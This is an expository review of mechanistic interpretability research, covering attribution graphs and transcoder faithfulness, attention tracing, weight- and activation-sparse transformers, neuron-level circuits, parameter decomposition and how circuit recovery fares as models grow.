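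An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens and the leftover errors. An error node sends signals to later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so any path traced back to it ends there. Full graphs can have millions of edges. Pruning usually removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

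### What is exact and what needs testing

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original network, and the contributions to each feature add up exactly to its input. But neither fact shows that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always output zero would also match the network exactly, because the error nodes would then contain the entire output of every MLP layer.

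*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for that prompt, because the errors are different for every input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Researchers therefore need experiments to test whether the original network responds to changes as the graph predicts.

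### How much the error nodes hide

Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes leave unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the share of the influence on the predicted token that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. If a path has three steps and a fifth of the input at each step comes from error nodes, completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

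For the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

| Replacement model | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length probably accounts for much of the gap in the last column. In another of their examples, paths from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A shorter path has fewer steps where errors can enter, so a CLT can get a much higher replacement score even if it explains each step only slightly better.

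Completeness can also stay high when the replacement model fits poorly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a language model and kept using the CLT from before the edit. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06, because the error nodes absorbed the mismatch. On prompts about other facts, neither score changed much.

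Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test network whose true features are known. A transcoder approximated its target with a normalised error of 0.01, yet the vectors its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, where 1 means identical directions. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that, in ordinary language models, transcoders disturbed the final predictions more than replacement models built from the network's own neurons did, even though their reconstruction errors were in the same range.

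### Changing features in the original network

A more direct test is to change a feature's contribution in the original network and see whether the predicted effects follow. Anthropic's graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one group of paths for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model's answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

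*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that these tests are partly independent of the replacement model because their results come from the original network, even though the features come from the transcoder. If the transcoder misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that failed to appear.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how much the later features changed. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean they came in exactly the same order.

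Some of this agreement may be automatic. If one feature writes to the residual stream and another reads from it directly, removing the first must change the second by roughly the amount on the edge, as long as attention stays frozen. Ameisen and colleagues call such direct effects "nearly forced" and say that the real test is whether knock-on effects occur. If a graph runs from feature A to B to C, for example, the test is whether suppressing A lowers C as well as B.

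They then made the same changes in the original network and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Over more layers, the effects diverged gradually in direction and badly in size, especially with larger transcoders. The frozen normalisation may be part of the cause, because the original network rescales its activations after a change and the replacement doesn't.

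The case studies used less strict tests. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest, and they call this validation "very coarse". Their results are much better evidence for broad claims, such as that the last digit has its own path, than for the exact strength of an edge.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a similar test on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model that processes text and images in separate streams. They built graphs for 86 features. From each graph they chose 30 influential features, ablated them one at a time in the original model, and measured the effect on the other 29.

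| Measure (average) | Graphs for image features | Graphs for text features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target's input from features | 46% | 84% |
| Share from error nodes | 30% | 3.5% |
| Rank correlation with measured effects | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Linear correlation with measured effects | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The text graphs left much less unexplained but ranked the effects less accurately. The linear correlation, which depends mainly on the strongest links, is nearly the same for both, so most of the difference in ranking accuracy comes from the weaker links. The 86 features came from the researchers' own case studies, so they aren't a random sample. Even so, a small share of error does not seem to guarantee that a graph predicts interventions well.

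### The right output by another mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output and still compute it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that receives a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If $x$ is −3, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 3.

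When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these neurons. Then Olah made one particular list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in about 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. On $p$, $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it outputs 1 for each of the first three numbers. This output is correct and uses one active feature instead of three, so the sparsity penalty is lower. But the original network doesn't treat $p$ specially.

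The ordinary features for those three numbers also have to turn off on $p$, or the transcoder would count them twice. In a simplified version, the feature for the first number might become $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, with matching changes to the other two. This still gives the right output on (1, 0, 0), but on (0.9, 0.8, 0) the transcoder outputs (0.1, 0, 0) while the network outputs (0.9, 0.8, 0). If such lists are rare in the training data, the average error stays low.

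Olah's remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at $p$, the two Jacobians in this example are

$$J_{\mathrm{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the first number changes only the first output in the network, but changes all three in the transcoder. Olah added a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between the two tables, which is 6 here, and estimated it with random vectors to save compute. This removed the memorising feature, although some ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

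The remedy may not carry over easily to real networks. A transcoder can artificially match the slopes by using barely active features with large weights. Also, if a network stores features in superposition, its Jacobian contains many small side effects that a readable imitation shouldn't match. Olah presents the work as preliminary. It shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does in language models.

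### Whether training rewards skipped steps

Olah notes that imitating a network one layer at a time limits how far a transcoder can diverge from it, because the transcoder has to match the network's state after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom, since features from an early layer can supply the output of later layers directly. Other researchers argue that the usual training objective encourages CLTs to skip steps in this way, even when the network takes them.

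They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1) \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1) \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

Either $e$ or $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 if $a$ and $b$ are equal. The second layer has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only if the values within each pair differ. The network therefore needs two steps, and it can't give the answer unless the second layer receives the first layer's results.

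A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Four first-layer features each activated on a different one of the four inputs whose answer is "true" and wrote the second layer's output directly. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the network perfectly, but they kept both steps.

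The proposed explanation is that a CLT's training penalty rises with each active feature, but rises only a little when a feature that is already active writes to more layers. Anthropic's penalty depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{4}$, or 2, while four separate features would have a total length of 4. Both can reconstruct the network equally well, so training favours the single feature.

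Anthropic's usual interventions could miss such a shortcut. Because a CLT feature writes to several layers, the researchers choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed. If the range covered both layers of the toy network, the intervention would overwrite the second layer's real response, and the lookup table would appear correct. Changing only the first layer's output would expose the problem, because the real second neuron would respond even though the CLT's graph has no connection that would let it.

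The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the features' total direct contribution to the predicted token came from the first two layers with a CLT, but with per-layer transcoders the running total grew steadily with depth. The two kinds of transcoder for Gemma came from different groups, so other differences in training may have contributed to the difference in results.

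The researchers also examined how Gemma recites the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Per-layer transcoders had one group of features that promoted forms of "sell" and another that promoted present-tense verbs. The second group was active on 11 of 20 new prompts that listed such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing it changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The CLT had no counterpart to this group, and its graph suggested the model had simply memorised the text.

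The interventions are good evidence that the verb features can influence the output, but they don't prove that Gemma uses them when it recites the licence. The researchers accept that the CLT's account might be the correct one here. Anthropic had already noticed a similar conflict. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but this loop didn't appear in the CLT's graph. Ameisen and colleagues say the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the original network contains the loop. But when several layers only amplify the same feature, combining them makes a graph easier to read without hiding a real step.

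One reader of the argument asked for inputs, such as values between −1 and 1, on which the toy network and its CLT give different answers. This reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers answered that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input and still be different methods. Another reader thought the CLT had just missed a feature in this case, and the researchers responded that the training objective makes such misses likely.

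A third reader had already tried the fix that the researchers considered most promising, a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to. In CLTs for Qwen 3, it made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the penalty on writing to layers may not be the whole explanation.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Several groups have built their own versions of circuit tracing. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, reports that these groups reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares the method with a circuit that other researchers had found by hand and that GPT-2 small uses to pick a later year. Goodfire chose this task because it depends heavily on MLP layers, the part of the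 network that a CLT imitates.

Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The graph showed a dense flow of information from the "11" to the end of the prompt, with most of the features in the later layers. This broadly agrees with the circuit found by hand. Many influential features promoted larger numbers, and in ordinary text some of them were active just before the largest number in a sequence.

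The details differed more. Goodfire varied the first year and calculated which endings each feature would promote:

- The feature that contributed most to the ending 18 promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the first year, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. The neurons in the hand-found circuit adjust to the first year.
- Another feature was active only when the first year ended in 06 to 14, and mainly promoted endings from 10 to 30.
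- A third was active only for 1711.
- A fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs.
- One feature promoted even endings after odd years. In ordinary text, it was active before the second half of a contrast, for example at the "and" in "pros and cons".

Goodfire considers the results a successful replication because the CLT found relevant, interpretable features without the laborious experiments behind the original circuit. But it describes the overall picture as less clean and says that some narrow features look more like lookups for special cases. It suggests that sparse replacement models may break a computation down differently from how the network does.

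It also offers more ordinary explanations. The hand-found circuit is based on many prompts, while Goodfire selected its features using one, so averaging over more prompts might have removed some distractions. The method for calculating each feature's effect also treats the feature in isolation, and it was designed for the parts of a transformer rather than for CLT features, which write to many layers.

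If the CLT had replaced a general comparison with a set of special cases, as Olah's transcoder did on a smaller scale, it would be expected to have narrow features like these. But the features could also be real parts of GPT-2 that the study of neurons missed. Goodfire reports no interventions on them in the original network, so its comparison can't show which explanation is right.

### Tracing attention

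Because the original method freezes attention, its graphs show what information moved between positions but not why. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows little more than a link from the first "Sally" to the prediction, not how the model selected that word to copy. Ameisen and colleagues found that this omission made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

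Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting up the score that determines how strongly a head attends from one position to another. The score depends on the activations at both positions, $x_q$ and $x_k$. If each of these is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j \left( v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j \right)$$

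Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the activations of features at the two positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. The full formula also has bias and error terms.

In the example, the heads attended to "Sally" partly because features there marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed those features in the inputs the relevant heads use to decide where to attend, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, so other heads had probably been compensating.

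Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku checks facts, such as whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and other heads did so when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". There was no clear evidence that the model first recalled the colour of a banana and then compared it with the word in the question. The features on the word "banana" didn't explain why the model judged one colour right and the other wrong, so a graph without the heads would have missed the main difference between the two cases.

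To show which heads carried each signal, this extension replaces the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. Influence through the MLP layers is then no longer linear, so the explanation may hold only very close to the prompt under study. Error nodes also remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question, the researchers found features that mark the correct answer, but error nodes hid much of how the model had worked out which answer was correct.

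Researchers have since tried to avoid this trade-off. The research group OpenMOSS combines transcoders with a readable replacement for attention, and Neuronpedia can generate the resulting graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B. *Cross-Layer TopK* changes how a CLT divides its active features among layers. With 360 active features per token, the change raised the average replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 on 100 prompts. Neither score measures whether a CLT skips steps, so these gains don't address that objection.

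Another option is to change the network itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90 percent of the influence in ten graphs then required 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. The graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained network, and the ordinary GPT-2 may do the same tasks differently.

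## Conditions under which circuits can be recovered

How easily researchers can recover a circuit depends on the network as well as the method. For example, retraining GPT-2 so that its heads attend to fewer positions made its attribution graphs much smaller. Researchers have suggested that few connections, the right units of analysis, a precisely defined task and a small model should all make recovery easier. The best evidence for a condition comes from experiments that vary only that condition, but many studies adopt one at the start and never vary it.

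### Sparse connections

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to every channel (dimension) of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many channels.

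The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token. Each node was a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. Each edge was one nonzero weight. They fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training data.

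They isolated the effect of sparsity by comparing a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python equally well overall. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. When they removed only a circuit from the network, task performance collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient under mean ablation.

Part of the 16-fold difference may reflect the choice of nodes. If a dense model stores a concept as a direction across hundreds of channels, a circuit made of single channels will be large even if the computation is simple. The comparison shows that sparse training aligns a computation with parts that are easy to count, but it does not show that the dense model's computation is more complicated.

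The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string, which raises the score of the matching closing mark. If this account is right, the head's query should not depend on the text. When the researchers fixed the query at a constant across all their training data, the loss rose less than a fifth as much as when they removed it.

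A second circuit led to predictions about mistakes. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues concluded that one head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. If they are right, an unmatched open bracket in a comment should make the model close a flat list as if it were nested, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it as if it were flat. Both errors occurred, and the long lists caused the same error in the full model, with nothing ablated, and in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than most ablation scores because the researchers changed only the text, so the network stayed in states it produces by itself.

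The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. For the bracket circuit, they dropped some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two signals to compensate. They acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing. Early tests were much harder to pass when the researchers replaced supposedly irrelevant parts with values from random training examples instead of averages.

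The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of comparable ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. At a fixed size, sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable. Wider models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

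They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two side by side with "bridges", small networks that translate activations from one to the other before every attention and MLP layer. Then they prompted the models with a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's channel that encodes the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that some signals in the sparse model have counterparts in the dense one, but the connections between those signals could still differ.

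Sparsity also seems to make single weights easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The comparison included a sparse and a dense model trained on the same simple stories. Sparse connections therefore clearly help, but they are not necessary if researchers can find equally clear circuits in dense models.

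### Sparse activity

A network can also have dense weights but few active neurons. *Sparse Transformer* describes a small model trained on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at once. To test how readable the neurons were, the researchers had a language model describe the texts that activated each one, then predict from that description alone whether the neuron would be active on other texts. It was right 87 percent of the time (guessing would score 50 percent), compared with 61 percent for a dense network that predicted the stories about equally well and 67 percent for a dense network of the same width.

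The researchers then looked for circuits on 16 prompts, such as "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model completes with "eat". They added neurons until the circuit alone gave the expected word at least 95 percent of its normal probability. This worked for 15 of the prompts, with a median of 12 neurons. They also removed each circuit from the full network to see how much of the probability was left:

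| Expected word | Neurons in the circuit | Probability kept by the circuit alone | Probability left after removing the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 96% | 1% |
| eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| treasure | 12 | 95% | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 91% |

In four of the 15 successful cases, more than half of the probability remained. The researchers attribute this to redundant pathways. But this measure exaggerates the redundancy for "mirror" because its normal probability is 99.9 percent. Removing the three neurons lowers the odds from roughly 1,000 to 1 to about 9 to 1, so they contribute a great deal even though the prediction stays the same.

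These experiments show that a network can have readable neurons and still be redundant. It is plausible that sparse activity makes circuits smaller, but the experiments do not show this, because the researchers looked for circuits only in the sparse network. So far, they have compared it with dense networks only at the level of single neurons.

### Neurons as units

Small circuits also exist in ordinary dense models, at least if researchers count the right parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". Earlier researchers had often compared sparse autoencoder features with the outputs of MLP layers and concluded that features gave much smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of individual neurons, which an MLP layer computes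 first and then mixes to produce its output.

This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to give individual neurons distinct roles. The coordinates of the mixed output are not singled out in this way.

The second change was to replace integrated gradients with relevance patching, another way of scoring each part's importance. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them destroyed almost all of the behaviour. That is about as few units as with sparse autoencoders, and neurons have no reconstruction error that could contain part of the computation. Since the network and the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that the choice of units matters, and that a circuit can have few nodes without sparse training.

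The connections between the neurons are too numerous to read one at a time. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to keep 80 percent of the behaviour. The circuit for closing strings in the weight-sparse model had 9 edges, although the tasks and tests differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, neuron circuits also changed with almost every prompt.

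To see whether neurons form understandable steps, Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they selected 23 by hand and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. Five of the six groups changed the model's answer on the Dallas question, but the "state" group did not. The groups match steps that Anthropic had earlier found in another model by using transcoders, but this match is weaker evidence because the researchers already knew those steps when they sorted the neurons.

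### Whether neurons were ever the problem

The case for sparse autoencoders and transcoders rests largely on the belief that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this belief came from misread evidence. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata helped write, presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. According to the new essay, no later neuron reads the combination of those neurons back out, so no car feature was hidden there.

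The essay also reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, an image network, were easy to interpret. After Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, but still did not combine unrelated ones. At least in this network, the architecture contributed more to unreadable neurons than the model's limited size did.

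For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. These figures depend on which activations researchers ignore as too weak and on what they count as one job. For example, one neuron responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". Cammarata sees these as successive extensions of one concept, but someone who saw only the first and last might call them unrelated.

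A neuron can also seem to represent unrelated concepts because researchers examine only what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also examined what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

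Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. So a circuit can be large and have many overlapping paths even when its neurons are readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. But even with a good description of every neuron, researchers would still have to work out which connections produce a given behaviour.

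### Splitting weights instead of activations

Some mechanisms may not fit into neurons or heads at all. Parameter decomposition looks for them in the weights. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, so that is a natural place to search. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present a recent version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix $W_l$ as a sum of simple pieces:

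$$W_l \approx \sum_c U_c^l \left(V_c^l\right)^\top$$

Each piece $c$ measures how much of the direction $V_c^l$ is in its input and writes that amount of the direction $U_c^l$ to its output. The matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows the method to separate mechanisms that use overlapping directions. A small example shows why the pieces need not match single neurons or channels:

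$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = 2\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 1), the second piece contributes nothing because 1 − 1 = 0, so removing it leaves the output at (4, 4). The first piece contributes nothing on the input (1, −1). If these are the only inputs that occur, each needs only one piece. Splitting the matrix into its two columns would be worse, because both inputs need both columns. But if the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the columns would be the better choice. The right decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

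VPD trains the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and as few as possible are needed on any input. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not harm the output. Its predecessor tested this with random combinations, while VPD searches for the combinations that do the most damage. A decomposition is therefore less likely to pass only because the test missed the harmful ablations.

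Small networks with known mechanisms provide the most direct evidence because researchers can compare the recovered parts with the right answer, which they cannot do in the studies of neurons in Llama and Qwen. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, parameter decomposition can recover mechanisms that don't line up with single neurons, heads or layers, including some that operate on features in superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the predecessor of their method, which identified the known mechanisms better than the first method of this kind had.

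The researchers also applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The pieces in its attention layers usually spanned several heads. If that reflects how the model works, a circuit made of whole heads could not separate the computations these pieces perform. The researchers traced circuits for choosing possessive pronouns and closing brackets, and edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. But they had no known circuit to compare with, and they note that calling the pieces true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

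Researchers can't isolate a mechanism that spans several heads by selecting whole heads, so an exact match requires suitable units in at least some cases. For an ordinary language model, researchers still have to assume which units are suitable. Neurons, features and pieces of weights can each produce useful circuits, but the results don't show that any of them matches how the network's computation is actually divided.

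### A well-specified task and circuit

On ordinary text, researchers often can't tell whether two circuits differ because the network uses two mechanisms or because the prompts combine several tasks. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, avoided this problem by writing the rules of the task. Their networks predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics. In a basic task, the network has proofs of $p$ and of $q$ and must prove "$p$ and $q$". In a combined task, it must prove "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" without a proof of $r$, so it must choose the left side and then apply the same rule as in the basic task. Names and irrelevant premises vary at random, but the rules stay fixed.

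Sheng and Fu trained versions of an eight-layer transformer with between 0 and 90 percent of the weights set to zero. They extracted three kinds of circuit. The smallest contained only the parts needed to preserve the prediction, a broader one added the parts that read, write and route information around them, and the last came from pruning until the loss reached a fixed level. They then compared the circuits from a dense network with those from a network with 75 percent of its weights set to zero.

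Sheng and Fu found little overlap between the circuits when they compared groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The overlap was much higher when they compared the ten highest-ranked attention heads in each circuit. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random.

Suppose the same 40 heads tie for ten places in each of two networks. If a program always takes the lowest-numbered heads, it chooses the same ten for both networks, and the overlap is perfect. If it chooses at random, the two lists share 2.5 heads on average. The perfect overlap would come from the numbering of the heads, so it would not be evidence that the networks are similar.

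Low overlap doesn't prove that the networks use different mechanisms either, because training may give the same function to different heads in each network. To show that two networks work differently, researchers would need to match the heads by what they do.

Other claims were much less sensitive to differences in extraction. Sheng and Fu trained several networks further on the combined tasks, starting from different earlier versions. When they repeated the extraction or changed how the graph represented attention, the circuits kept the same order by size. Accuracy gains were largest in networks whose circuits for combined tasks had the largest share of parts not found in the circuits for the basic tasks. In the sparse network, removing these extra parts lowered accuracy on the combined tasks but mostly preserved it on the basic ones.

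The study is good evidence that researchers have to specify which kind of circuit they mean and how they compare it. The Lean tasks were as well defined as a task can be, yet the choice of circuit and comparison could still change the conclusion. The study doesn't test whether a precise task makes circuits easier to recover, since every network had the same tasks. The experiments by Rai and colleagues are more relevant to that question. In those experiments, two mixed tasks produced a single faithful circuit, and a narrow task definition helps to prevent such mixtures.

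### Scale

The first prominent test on a large model was *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, published by Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2023. They studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small), selects the letter of a multiple-choice answer after identifying the correct answer.

Existing methods, including activation patching, worked on the larger model and identified a small set of heads and MLP layers that directly affected the answer. It was harder to explain what these components did. Some heads seemed to pick out the correct letter by its position in the list, such as third for C. This explanation worked reasonably well for ordinary questions but was only partial when the researchers replaced the usual labels with random letters.

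Researchers have since applied circuit methods to other large models, including CodeLlama-13B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Cammarata reports that neurons are similarly readable in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Size alone therefore does not prevent researchers from finding important parts or describing single neurons. But none of these projects had a known circuit to check against, so they can't show whether recovery becomes less accurate as models grow.

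The number of parts that matter seems to grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, need on each token. The study kept each model's most active neurons, set the rest to zero, and looked for the smallest number it could keep without raising the loss by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token.

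Twenty times as many neurons can form about 400 times as many pairs, so the connections could become complicated even if each neuron is easy to describe. These figures cover everything a model does to predict ordinary text, but one narrow behaviour may still depend on only a few neurons, as subject–verb agreement does in Llama.

In weight-sparse models, greater size can even help. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and its circuits became smaller. Ordinary scaling also adds connections, so the result suggests that the growing number of connections is a bigger obstacle to recovering circuits than the number of neurons.

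Large laboratories are now putting less emphasis on fully decomposing their models. Google DeepMind had moved to more practical goals by late 2025. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) says that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year towards work that can help with AI safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate actual misbehaviour and the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These reasons are not evidence that circuits can't be recovered in large models.

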